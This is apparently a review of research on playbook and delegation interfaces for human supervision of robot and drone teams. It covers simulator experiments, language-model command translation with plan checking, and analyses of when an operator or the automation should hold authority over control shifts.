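The Adaptive Interface Management System (AIMS) was an attempt to combine such delegation with an interface that adapts to the operator. Jacobs, Chabuk and colleagues (2012), in *Design and evaluation of the Adaptive Interface Management System (AIMS)*, estimated the effects of three levels of automated assistance by analysis rather than by measuring people at work. They concluded that the higher levels would let one operator attend to more vehicles at a manageable workload. De Visser, Kidwell and colleagues (2013), in *Best of Both Worlds Design and Evaluation of an Adaptive Delegation Interface*, described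 AIMS as using a "mixed-initiative team model language" and tested whether operators understood it and remembered who was responsible for what.

Four of the people behind AIMS also worked on a language for writing plans that set the conditions for automatic action. *An Approach to Team Programming with Markup for Operator Interaction* (Brooks, de Visser and colleagues, 2013) represents each plan as a Petri net, a diagram of stages and the transitions between them. Tokens mark which stages the team has reached, and a transition happens only when all the tokens it needs are in place. If two boats are to search a harbour together, the transition to "search" can require a token from each, so the boat that arrives first waits for the other.

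The plan's designer can attach notes about the operator. These set how many options the operator sees at each decision, and can also limit how long the operator has before the system chooses. For example, the operator might get three search patterns and 30 seconds at a quiet point in the mission, but two patterns and 10 seconds at a busy one. The designer sets these limits in advance, based on how busy the operator is likely to be, so no sensor has to measure workload. The limits may be wrong if the mission goes differently than expected. The designer can also use notes to mark, for the interface, how important a message is or when a particular robot's video would be useful.

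Very few playbooks start a play on their own when the operator is overloaded. In the system by Brooks and colleagues, contingency plans can run alongside the main plan, but they respond to the state of the vehicle, such as a low battery, and not to the operator's workload. IMPACT's designers proposed "working agreements", rules set beforehand about which tasks the automation may take on and under what conditions. In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, software stepped in when participants performed poorly, but it always took over the same task, which the researchers had chosen in advance.

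A workload measurement can show that an operator needs help, but not what they want done. An operator who calls a play supplies this information, including the place and often the purpose. A system that starts a play on its own has to guess, and a wrong guess could send a drone away from something the operator was about to inspect. Whether a system should be allowed to start plays at all is also disputed.

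### Plays from spoken commands

In 2013, Miller, Draper and colleagues asked in *Enabling Dynamic Delegation Interactions with Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* how people could delegate to machines that didn't understand natural language. With language models, an operator can now describe a task in ordinary speech. The model may then select an existing play and fill in its details, or write a new one.

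Some developers give the model as little authority as possible. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced a $100 million contest for voice-controlled drone swarms. In the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026), people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI's technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm or choose targets. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that several defence officials favoured this limit for generative AI. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) describes what appears to be the same contest, whose results were not yet public on 19 November. Translation errors still matter under this limit, because a swarm can carry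 out a mistranslated order exactly as received.

*OrbitTAMP* (Takubo, Gammelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a spacecraft planning system that closely resembles Miller's playbook. An operator might tell a spacecraft to approach a target slowly, circle it for two orbits and then move 50 metres away. A language model records these instructions in a form and leaves everything else blank, including how long the approach should take. Conventional planners fill in the blanks from a chart of permitted manoeuvres without changing what the operator specified, and trajectory software checks that the result is safe and physically possible.

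With the most capable language models, the form matched the intended instructions exactly for 98 percent of the commands. With a smaller model, it matched for 75 percent, or 88 percent when a checking program prompted the model to revise its answers. The researchers generated their 300 test commands by computer, and real operators may phrase theirs less clearly.

Some commands can't be understood from the words alone. "Send the other one to the gate" makes sense only to someone who knows which robots are nearby. The interface in *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (2025) therefore prompts the operator to clarify, then shows its interpretation for approval before anything changes. *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations* (Ellis, Tran and colleagues, 2026) divides the work for underwater vehicles among several language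 models. One identifies the type of mission, while others check whether the vehicle can do it, plan it and carry it out in simulation. Each uses a structured description of the field, which serves much the same purpose as Miller's shared hierarchy. *SwarmChat* (Eumi, Abbass and Marcus, 2025) has both fixed commands for robot swarms and ones that users can customise.

### New plays and how to check them

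Language models can also write new routines, which Miller's prototype could not do. In *Auto-HSI* (Nazzari, Cerisara and colleagues, 2026), untrained operators demonstrate hand gestures and describe how a swarm should respond to them, and a language model writes the control code. People used the resulting interfaces to steer 50 simulated robots and change their formation, and one operator updated an interface while the robots were moving.

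A new play has no record of past use, so it needs checking before the robots carry it out. A basic safeguard is a list of permitted actions. In Majeed and Majid's *CommandSwarm* (2026), a safety filter first screens the operator's spoken or typed command. A language model then arranges permitted actions into a behaviour tree, a diagram that determines what a robot does next and what it tries if an action fails. Finally, a conventional program rejects any tree that is badly formed or contains an unlisted action.

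After training on 2,063 examples, the model produced acceptable trees for 72 percent of 50 test commands. With two sample answers in its instructions, it did so for 98 percent. But an acceptable tree may still do the wrong thing. If the operator wants robots to find a target and then turn red, a tree that turns them red before they find it could pass the checks because it uses only permitted actions. Majeed and Majid note that their checks don't prove the robots will behave safely.

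Other checks concern what the actions would do. The system in *Leveraging Adaptive Group Negotiation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models* (2026) tests each command in four stages to determine, among other things, whether the robot can physically carry it out and whether it is safe. When it rejects a command, it records the reason, much as Miller's planner reports why a plan won't work.

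Researchers check the order of actions using temporal logic, a notation for rules such as "rescue the injured before repairing the tank". In *As You Wish* (2026), which concerns farm robots, one language model plans the mission and another writes the rules for checking it, so no person has to be involved. This can catch a plan that contradicts the operator's command. However, if both models misread an ambiguous command in the same way, the wrong plan will pass.

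*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines logical rules with operator approval. The rules set the order in which robots may do tasks such as rescuing people and putting out fires. Within these limits, a language model writes the steps for each task, the operator reviews them, and an optimiser assigns them to robots. In a simulation with 40 robots, the model took up to 12 seconds to produce two ways of fighting a newly discovered fire. In another case, a drone searched for two minutes without finding the metal mesh needed for the preferred plan, so the system switched to water.

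Without the operator's review, plan quality, as judged against experts' plans, fell from 9.8 to 5.9, and the average number of completed tasks fell from 97.6 to 57.4, although planning took 2.5 seconds instead of 15.2. The logical rules and the optimiser evidently did not catch every poor plan.

*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) goes further and requires the operator to explicitly confirm a plan before the robots carry it out. This stops the language model from changing an approved plan, but an error the operator overlooks will still reach the robots. Pilots under time pressure have approved automated actions without noticing conflicts, and an operator with a swarm may have many more plans to approve. In an 11-minute simulation by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, one operator made 140 inputs, about one every five seconds.

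## Do playbooks help without adding workload?

A playbook saves attention only if calling, checking and correcting plays takes less attention than steering the robots directly. Researchers have compared the two in simulators since the early 2000s. Plays have often improved performance, especially when operators could also control the robots directly, but the evidence on whether plays reduce workload is mixed.

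### Capture the flag

*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments with RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants supervised up to eight robots against an opponent with the same number. They could direct the robots by setting waypoints (points on the map for a robot to drive to) or by calling plays, such as patrolling the border.

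In the first experiment, participants could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. With the playbook, they succeeded more often and finished sooner. In the second, they did better with a free choice of plays and waypoints than with plays alone, but reported slightly more workload.

The third experiment tested how much freedom an operator needs. Furukawa (2005), in *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface*, describes its eight interfaces, which differed in the commands available and in how many robots could receive each one. They included "superplays", which combined several plays into an attack, a defence or a mixture of both:

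| Commands available | One robot at a time | All robots together | Any group the operator selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Plays | Tested | | Tested |
| Superplays | | Tested | Tested |
| All three | | | Tested |

With four robots, participants did better with the flexible interfaces, which let them select a group, than with the restricted ones. This advantage disappeared with eight robots. Participants also reported more workload with eight robots than with four, and more with only waypoints than with plays.

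Plays therefore seem to lower workload, but choosing how to give each command can add some back. Suppose each robot needs a command every 40 seconds, giving one takes 3 seconds, and choosing between waypoints, plays and groupings takes another 2. Four robots take up 20 of the 40 seconds, so the operator has time to choose. Eight robots take up all 40, but would take up only 24 if the operator didn't have to choose.

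Furukawa tested this explanation with a computer model of the operator. The model divided the work into recognising the situation, deciding and giving commands, and ran for 1,000 simulated minutes with each combination of interface and number of robots. Workload was high when the operator could choose both the command and the group, particularly with eight robots.

This supports the explanation less than it seems to, because Furukawa assumed that more options would mean longer decisions. The model also underestimated workload for the interfaces that commanded all robots together. It fitted better after Furukawa changed its assumptions about how often the operator would need to step in. The model shows that longer decisions could explain the lost advantage, but other explanations remain possible.

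### The cost of changing strategy

Squire, Trafton and Parasuraman (2006) studied how interface type affects the time operators take to carry out tasks and to switch between them. A playbook could add time to either.

A single command doesn't necessarily make a task faster, because a routine written in advance may send robots on a longer route than an operator who can see the whole field would choose. Switching time also matters, since a playbook is supposed to make it easy to change strategy. One command can switch every robot from attack to defence, but the operator still has to work out what the new strategy requires and what to watch for.

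Even researchers who favoured delegation were cautious at this stage. Freedy, Weltman and colleagues (2007), in *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload*, wrote that RoboFlag had only partially validated the idea, on a relatively simple task. They listed increased or uneven workload and slow task switching as possible drawbacks. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, called the evidence preliminary and said it was unclear whether the benefits would hold under high workload and stress, when operators most need the help.

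A planner can also create work by changing its plans too often. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) varied how often automation replanned for an operator supervising a network of different types of uncrewed vehicles. They found that rapid replanning can raise workload and worsen performance. They did not test plays, but a playbook could have the same problem if its planner kept revising a running play and asked the operator to approve each change.

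### When no play fits

A play works best in the situations its designer had in mind. Fern and Shively (2009) and Shaw and colleagues (2010) tested playbooks for uncrewed aircraft in situations the plays did not fit. For instance, an operator might have a play for watching a building but none for following someone who leaves it, or a play for searching a road that assumes the road is open.

Having plays could make operators worse at handling such situations than if they had never had any. They might call a poorly fitting play out of habit, or trust it and stop checking. They might also be out of practice at steering by hand.

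Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, summarise the two earlier studies as showing that plays improved performance and workload compared with manual control or with automation that handled one aircraft at a time. But an overall benefit can hide harm in situations that plays don't fit. Suppose a mission has 20 events and an operator working by hand deals with 60 percent of them correctly. Plays fit 16 of the events and raise success on those to 80 percent, but lower it to 40 percent on the other four. The overall rate still rises to 72 percent. To find out whether plays cause harm when they don't fit, researchers have to analyse those events separately.

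### Plays against manual control

Fern and colleagues, from NASA, the US Air Force and several Israeli organisations, also ran their own experiment. Six pairs of participants shared three or five simulated drones. One partner watched a building in a city, and the other watched a suburban road. They had four tasks, in order of priority:

1. Fire on any military vehicle on which a gun appeared, after confirming the target with a second drone's camera.
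2. Track the other military vehicles.
3. Mark civilian vehicles as friendly.
4. Answer chat messages about the mission.

Each pair worked in three ways. In the manual condition, they steered the drones and cameras themselves. In another condition, they also had sensor tools, which showed where each camera was pointing, kept the view of the ground at a constant size, or linked several cameras to the same spot. In the third, they had three plays: watch one or more places, patrol a route, and prepare an attack. The attack play pointed the cameras at the target and readied the laser and missile, but the participant still had to fire. The table gives averages for each condition:

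| | Manual | Sensor tools | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, as a share of the maximum | 61.6% | 47.5% | 66.2% |
| Armed vehicles dealt with correctly | 56.2% | 32.3% | 60.4% |
| Time to deal with an armed vehicle in the city | 64.5 s | 32.2 s | 33.1 s |
| Civilian vehicles marked | 58.3% | 59.6% | 66.2% |
| Chat messages answered | 64.4% | 54.4% | 54.8% |
| Time to answer a chat message | 28.4 s | 32.1 s | 23.6 s |

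According to the abstract, plays gave better performance overall, with higher accuracy and the highest overall score. The ranking is correct, but the overall scores for plays and manual control did not differ significantly. The gap was 4.6 percentage points, and each score had a standard error of 3.6. Both plays and manual control were significantly better than the sensor tools.

Plays had clear advantages on some tasks. Participants marked significantly more civilian vehicles with plays than in either other condition, and answered chat messages faster. In the city, they dealt with armed vehicles in about half the time they took by hand, but on the road their times were similar in all three conditions. They were more accurate with plays than by hand only on civilian vehicles. Accuracy on armed vehicles was not significantly different, and tracking accuracy did not vary with the condition.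 The abstract also does not mention that participants answered significantly fewer chat messages with plays than by hand.

The scoring helps explain why these advantages made so little difference to the total. Participants earned 50 points for dealing with an armed vehicle but only 5 for marking a civilian one, and they lost 2 for each civilian vehicle they missed. A perfect score was 500 in a mission with three armed vehicles and seven other military ones. Plays led participants to mark about 2.4 more of the 30 civilian vehicles, which is worth 17 points, or 3 percent of the maximum. Speed earned no points, and Fern and colleagues argue that counting it would have favoured plays further. This is true for the city, but the sensor tools were just as fast as plays there and much less accurate, so speed alone didn't indicate good performance.

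NASA-TLX workload ratings did not differ significantly between the three conditions and averaged about half of the scale in each. Fern and colleagues suggest that the faster chat replies and better marking of civilian vehicles reflect spare capacity that the questionnaire did not detect. The unanswered messages suggest the opposite, and they acknowledge that plays may have narrowed participants' attention to the cameras. The ratings also didn't differ between three and five drones, although scores were significantly higher with five. Either the extra drones added little work, or the ratings were too coarse to detect the increase.

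A sample of twelve people is too small to show whether a difference of a few points is real. All of them were men aged 19 to 25 who played video games for at least ten hours a week, and none had flown a drone or served in the military. The missions lasted eight minutes. Partners shared drones, so one person's score could depend on the other's choices, but the analysis treated individuals, rather than pairs, as independent, which can make results look more certain than they are.

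### Twelve vehicles at once

Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017) tested plays on a larger scale with the IMPACT control station. In *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*, they conclude that the station helps one operator manage a dozen simulated vehicles effectively while defending a base.

This is encouraging for the station as a whole, but it is only weak evidence that the plays themselves helped, because IMPACT also chose vehicles, planned routes and recommended courses of action. An operator with these aids but no plays might do almost as well, particularly if choosing a suitable vehicle and route is the slow part of the job. To isolate the effect of the plays, researchers would have to keep the other aids and change only how the operator gives commands.

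### Operators who invented their own strategy

People sometimes manage robots as a group even when the interface offers no plays. *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007) describes four experiments with 80 participants in total. In one of them, 23 people guided three simulated robots to goals in a maze. Whenever a robot reached a goal, a new one appeared elsewhere. The researchers had measured how quickly each kind of robot's performance fell when the operator neglected it. They used this to predict how long the task would take, assuming that operators would attend to the robots one after another.

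In the most complicated mazes, people who had to teleoperate two or three of the robots did better than predicted. They didn't have enough time to guide each robot in turn, so they instead spread the robots across the maze and moved whichever one was near a goal, ignoring goals that were far from every robot. Goodrich and colleagues compare this to zone defence in sport, in which each player covers an area instead of following one opponent.

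The researchers had not planned to test this strategy, and they did not compare people who used it with people who could not. The finding is still useful evidence that overloaded operators may want to command a group instead of steering each robot. But the operators had to do all the steering themselves, when a play could have spread the robots out for them.

Another experiment did include a command for the whole team. Eleven people used three robots to tag three opponents, and each tag took two robots at once. A game of Tetris interrupted them at random times, and they could neither see nor control the robots during these interruptions. In one version, the robots stopped after carrying out a team command to move. Very few people used the command, and when they did, the robots performed poorly during the interruptions. In another version, the robots wandered or followed opponents by themselves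 after the move. More people used the team command, and the robots stayed in contact with opponents much more during interruptions than in a similar version without team commands.

The drawback was that the robots made fewer contacts while the operator was attending to them. Goodrich and colleagues think operators spent this time planning, and that their plans kept working when they had to look away. This trade-off may be worthwhile for an operator with several other duties, but perhaps not for one who can watch the robots throughout.

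Automation that frees attention also makes it easier to miss a problem. In a third experiment, 16 people guided one robot while solving arithmetic problems. When they could set waypoints instead of steering continuously, they took longer to notice that the robot had stopped, unless an alarm and a flashing icon alerted them. Playbooks will probably need similar alerts, such as IMPACT's warning that a vehicle will be late.

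The remaining experiment looked at how operators should adjust a group plan. Thirty people chose routes for three robots that had to cross dangerous ground and reach three places at the same time or in a set order. They used four displays:

- a graph of risk against arrival time
- a map on which they could change one robot's route
- a list of possible arrival times
- bars that showed the risk to each robot and to the team

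When they made a change, software adjusted the other robots to keep the timing right.

NASA-TLX workload ratings were significantly higher with the map than with the other displays, and participants chose significantly riskier routes. The map was faster only when they had to keep robots out of a forbidden area. Controlling routes directly therefore took more effort and usually led to worse plans. It may be better to let operators adjust a play by changing what matters to them, such as risk or timing, and leave the routes to the planner. They still need the map when the route itself is the problem.

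### Why flexibility helps

If automation by itself produced the benefit, plays alone should have done as well as a free choice in RoboFlag, and the sensor tools should have improved on manual control. A simple calculation shows why having an alternative can matter more. Suppose a play completes a task in 10 seconds when it suits the situation and in 40 when it doesn't, and that it suits 70 percent of situations. Waypoints always take 20 seconds. The average times are then

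- plays only: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 19 seconds
- waypoints only: 20 seconds
- the better of the two each time: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13 seconds

Neither method is much better than the other, but an operator who knows when to use each saves at least 6 seconds per task. The software speeds up work in the situations its designer foresaw, and the operator can tell when those situations have ended.

The saving is smaller in practice because choosing takes time. If choosing takes 2 seconds, the average rises to 15 seconds, and if it takes 6, the operator gains nothing over using plays alone. A delay like this could explain why the advantage disappeared with eight robots.

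Better plays would also reduce the value of letting operators choose between a play and manual control. If the play suited 95 percent of situations, always calling it would average 11.5 seconds, and choosing perfectly would save only 1 second. An operator who needed 2 seconds to decide would be better off always calling the play. The RoboFlag results may therefore depend partly on how crude its plays were. Average times also don't reflect how serious the exceptions are. An operator might need manual control only once in a hundred tasks, but need it then to stop a robot from driving into a crowd.

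More options don't always give an operator useful flexibility. The sensor tools in the NASA and Air Force experiment could help with several tasks, and participants found them about as easy to use as the plays, but participants did worse with the tools than without them. Fern and colleagues attribute this partly to inexperience, since participants had to work out when each tool would help, while every play matched a task they already had. They warn that the plays' benefit depended on this match. In a mission that changes often, a small set of plays is unlikely to fit, and operators need an easy way to modify them.

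Short experiments can misestimate both the effort of using plays and the effort of steering by hand. Someone who uses a playbook for months will learn which plays to trust, so choosing should get faster. They will also get less practice at steering by hand, so manual control may get slower. Players of video games may find manual control easier than other operators would, which would make plays look less valuable than they are. The experimenters also scripted the plays for tasks they had designed themselves, which would make plays look more valuable.

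Language models could write a new play when none fits, but the operator would then have to check an unfamiliar plan, possibly at a busy moment. As in the simulation by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, this review can improve the results but takes time, so it could use up the time the operator saves by not having to plan.

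## Who should decide when control shifts?

With a playbook, operators normally decide when to hand over work. Miller and Parasuraman argued in 2007 that this is usually right, because people already know how to delegate to each other and can delegate to machines in much the same way. Operators also know about their own changes, but can miss or misunderstand those that a system makes.

The main objection to letting operators decide is that those who badly need help may be too busy to ask for it. Some decisions also come too fast for a person to make.

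### Workload against unpredictability

Miller and Parasuraman describe a trade-off between competence (how much the operator and the automation can do together), the operator's workload, and how unpredictable the automation is to the operator. More competence means more decisions. Leaving them to the operator raises workload, while leaving them to the automation means it will sometimes do things the operator didn't expect. A better design can reduce both workload and unpredictability, but within one design, lowering one tends to raise the other.

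Suppose three drones searching a coastline need 12 decisions an hour about where to go next, and each takes the operator 10 seconds. An operator who makes all 12 spends two minutes an hour and isn't surprised by any of them. Leaving nine to the automation saves a minute and a half, but any of those nine may be unexpected. If the system also decides when to step in, the operator may not know which nine decisions it made.

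This is a useful way to compare designs, but it doesn't always hold. A drone that always returns when its battery falls to 20 percent makes a decision for the operator without surprising anyone who knows the rule. Unpredictability therefore depends on both how much the automation decides and how complicated its rules are. Better displays can also reduce it. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues) found that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent. Letting them choose the level of transparency was no better than a fixed setting, so giving operators a choice does not always help.

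Some evidence suggests that changing levels of automation weakens operators' awareness. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, summarise US Air Force experiments on a simulator for supervising several drones. In some, participants assigned new photography tasks to the drones and then changed their routes. They did better when both steps had a similar level of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. Ruff and Calhoun think people with mixed levels lost track of what the automation was doing, and warn that fine adjustments during a mission could cancel the benefit of automating. The experimenters set these levels, so operators who choose their own might be less confused.

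Frequent shifts in control can themselves also be disruptive. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes an experiment in which a tracking task alternated between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. Very short cycles made performance worse.

### Too busy to delegate

Rouse, who developed adaptive aiding, argued for letting the system decide because a person with enough spare capacity to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task with little or no help. An overloaded operator gains nothing by delegating a 12-second job that takes 15 seconds to hand over. Plays weaken this argument, because a single command can hand over several minutes of work. But the operator still has to realise they need help and decide which play to call.

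Early experiments that Inagaki reviews give mixed evidence on whether the person or the computer should decide when to start automation. In a 1991 experiment, participants managed resources more efficiently when they decided for themselves whether to automate a tracking task. A 1993 experiment found a slight disadvantage when the computer started the automation. However, Harris and colleagues found that leaving the decision to people could be less beneficial when workload changed suddenly or unexpectedly. They also found that tired people were less likely to turn on the automation, even when they were supposed to use it.

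### The rejected take-off

Inagaki, a Japanese systems engineer, used probability theory to work out when a machine should have authority. His example is an engine failure while an aircraft is accelerating along the runway. Pilots have a simple rule based on V1, a speed calculated for each take-off. Below V1 they should stop, and from V1 onwards they should take off and then make an emergency landing. Inagaki's reasoning goes as follows:

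1. The pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, understand the situation, decide, and start braking if necessary.
2. The alert may be false. A burst tyre or a bird strike can also feel like an engine failure, so the pilot may misjudge the situation or hesitate.
3. Wrong and late decisions have costs, which depend on the situation.
4. For each possible division of authority, one can calculate the expected loss after an alert, by multiplying the cost of each outcome by its probability and adding the results.
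5. The pilot or the computer should have authority, whichever gives the smaller expected loss.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the answer changes with speed. Suppose 10 percent of alerts below V1 are false. A computer that follows the rule stops the aircraft after every alert. A pilot recognises half the false alerts and so stops needlessly after only 5 percent of alerts, but decides too late after 10 percent.

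| | Far below V1 | Almost at V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a needless stop | 1 | 5 |
| Cost of a late decision | 0.1 | 20 |
| Expected loss if the pilot decides | 0.05 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.05 × 5 + 0.10 × 20 = 2.25 |
| Expected loss if the computer decides | 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 | 0.10 × 5 = 0.50 |

Far below V1, the pilot is the better choice because the pilot has better judgement and hesitation does little harm with plenty of runway left. Just below V1, a late attempt to stop may send the aircraft off the end of the runway, so the computer is the better choice if the pilot is late more than 1.25 percent of the time. A pilot who never hesitated would be the better choice at both speeds.

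Inagaki's full analysis shows the same pattern. The pilot should have authority at speeds far below V1, and the computer should have it just below V1 if the pilot might hesitate. Between these speeds, who should have authority depends on the situation. Therefore, neither should have authority throughout the take-off.

An alternative is to make the pilot's decision easier. The usual alert reports an engine failure, which the pilot has to interpret because it means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it. Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999) found in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* that a display showing "Go" or "Abort" worked better. But according to Inagaki, experiments by the same three researchers showed that decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority could pass to the computer.

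The analysis is a strong argument for machine authority only when there is almost no time to decide, a late decision would do serious harm, and the computer can recognise the event reliably. A drone about to hit a power line may meet these conditions. They usually aren't met when an operator has four drones and a growing queue of messages, because a ten-second delay is rarely disastrous and the computer can't easily tell which job the operator would want to give up.

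### Warning the operator or acting

A system that detects danger can warn the person instead of taking control. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compare these options for a car whose driver has not reacted to sudden braking by the car in front. The probability that a warning prevents an accident is

P(system detects the danger) × P(system detects that the driver isn't braking) × P(driver responds in time)

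Automatic braking removes the last of the three probabilities. If they are 0.95, 0.98 and 0.80, a warning prevents about 74 of 100 accidents and automatic braking prevents about 93.

False alarms are equally common under both options, but a needless warning is annoying, while needless braking could cause a rear-end collision. Suppose these 100 dangerous moments occur among 100,000 safe ones in which the driver isn't braking, and the system mistakes 0.1 percent of the safe ones for danger, producing about 100 false alarms. Automatic braking prevents 19 more accidents than warnings do, so it is the better option if needless braking does, on average, less than about a fifth of the harm of an accident. If danger were ten times rarer, needless braking would have to do less than about a fiftieth of the harm. Letting the machine decide is easier to justify for a slow ground robot, which can usually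 stop without endangering anyone.

People may not accept machine authority even when it makes a system safer, as Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) point out in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*. In driving-simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan describe, drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They were less willing to accept a system that stopped them from changing lanes when a faster car was approaching from behind, although it prevented more accidents than a warning did. The simulated system never made mistakes, so errors can't explain their reluctance.

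Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. This would also help explain the conflicts for control in the mobile-robot experiments, where the switcher took over from operators who had stopped to inspect a sign. As a compromise, Inagaki and Sheridan propose a steering wheel that gets stiffer when a lane change looks dangerous, but that the driver can still turn by pushing harder. This lets the driver correct a false alarm, but it prevents fewer accidents when the system is right.

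### Direct comparisons

A team funded by the Swiss National Science Foundation compared the two approaches in a simulation of a highly automated industrial process. Thirty-six people trained for three hours and then worked for four, partly in noise and partly in quiet. The level of automation changed in response to events for one group and in response to the participant's performance for another. The third group chose the level themselves.

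No group clearly performed better than the others. People who chose the level of automation managed the system more actively and were more confident. Those whose automation responded to their performance reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than either of the other groups.

Participants with the performance trigger had less control over the automation and also reported more workload, so this last result doesn't fit a simple trade-off in which operators accept unpredictability in exchange for less workload. The extra workload may come from keeping track of automation that reacts to one's own mistakes. The group with the event trigger didn't have this problem, and an event is usually easier to anticipate than a drop in one's own performance.

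Kidwell and colleagues (2012) found a pattern closer to the trade-off. In their experiment, which Ruff and Calhoun summarise, the same people supervised simulated drones in two kinds of mission. In some missions they could change the level of automation for analysing images at any time, and in others the level depended on their performance. When they set the level themselves, they were slightly better at noticing changes in a separate task but took slightly longer over the images. Managing the automation seems to have kept them alert but taken some of their time.

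Calhoun and colleagues ran related experiments on the same simulator. In the first, changing the level of automation based on performance on five types of task led to better results than keeping it fixed, and participants preferred it. But the system raised the level more often than it lowered it, so people tended to stay at high levels, where they are more likely to become complacent. The researchers then made it easier for the level to fall. Participants spent more time at lower levels, and they still analyzed images faster and more accurately than with a fixed level.

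The next experiment, reported in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues, 2013), tested whether the performance trigger was responsible for this benefit by comparing it with changes based only on elapsed time. Performance did not differ significantly between the two groups, which had 24 people in total. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the trigger, and the comparison wasn't entirely even because the group with the trigger had significantly more changes of level. If scheduled changes do work as well, they have the advantage that operators can learn when to expect them.

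Differences in task explain some of the conflicting results. Harris and colleagues found a disadvantage for human control when workload rose suddenly, the situation Rouse was concerned about. The Swiss experiment was not a strong test of Rouse's argument, because noise that lasts for hours is stressful but leaves people time to choose a level of automation. The trigger matters too, since the two automatic triggers in that experiment had different effects on people with the same task and training. Training might also matter, because operators could learn to predict a trigger or to delegate faster, but none of these experiments varied the amount of training.

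Which approach looks better also depends on what is measured. Letting operators choose the level of automation tends to help their confidence and their ability to notice things outside the main task, while automatic changes can save time on the main task.

### Approval, veto and rules set in advance

Many designs give the operator and the system different parts of the decision. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, distinguishes seven degrees of authority, which resemble the ten levels of automation but include one at which the automation only comments on the operator's own plan. Applied to changes of control, the main compromises are:

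| Arrangement | What the operator must do during the task | If the operator is too busy | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Check and answer each proposal | Nothing changes | The operator |
| Veto | Check each proposal before time runs out | The change goes ahead | The system, unless the operator objects |
| Trigger set in advance | Notice when the trigger has acted | The change goes ahead | The operator, before knowing the exact situation |
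| Action with an announcement | Understand the change as it happens | The change goes ahead | The system, under its designers' rules |

Suppose a system proposes to take over a drone's camera. The operator is busy for 20 seconds, then needs 5 seconds to check the proposal. If the system needs approval, it takes over after 25 seconds. If it needs only the absence of a veto within 10 seconds, it takes over after 10, before the operator has seen the proposal. A veto therefore saves attention mainly by letting the operator ignore proposals. An operator who checks every proposal does as much work as under approval and also has to meet a deadline.

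In a computer simulation that Inagaki describes, Furukawa and colleagues compared automation that needs the operator's approval, automation that acts unless the operator vetoes it, and automation that acts first and informs the operator afterwards. The task was part of the emergency procedure for a leaking steam generator in a nuclear power plant. The veto gave the shortest expected completion time, while informing the operator afterwards gave the lowest workload. The best arrangement can depend on whether the designer cares more about speed or workload. The simulation used a model of the operator, so it didn't test whether real people would notice a bad proposal in time.

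A veto also has to work in practice. Miller cautions that an operator may not be able to intervene soon enough, and that intervening may make the system unstable. In *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, Inagaki (2005) describes the 1994 Airbus crash at Nagoya, which happened after the pilot accidentally selected a mode that made the aircraft climb. The pilot was allowed to take control, but failed to do so because he tried to descend without following the correct procedure to cancel the mode, and the autopilot counteracted his inputs more strongly. *Teaming with Technology*, a review of experiments on adaptive automation, likewise favours changes that people can quickly override.

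When there is no time for a veto, Inagaki suggests that the system should announce an action while carrying it out. He calls this level 6.5 because it falls between acting unless vetoed (level 6) and informing the operator afterwards (level 7). The announcement reduces the risk that the operator will misunderstand what is happening and work against the system, but it can't prevent a wrong action.

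Operators can also approve emergency actions in advance. Inagaki's example is a Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. After a warning to pull up, the pilots applied full thrust but forgot to retract the speed brakes, wing panels they had extended to descend faster. There is almost no reason to use full thrust and speed brakes together, so Inagaki argues that the aircraft could have retracted the brakes automatically. Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft goes further and takes control if the pilot ignores a warning.

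Setting a trigger in advance lets the operator decide when control should shift at a less busy time. For example, an operator might authorise a drone to leave its search area if another aircraft comes within 200 metres. But they may later forget the rule, or the mission may change so that the rule no longer makes sense. These risks are smaller for a rule with a clear condition and a limited action than for general permission to help whenever the operator seems overloaded.

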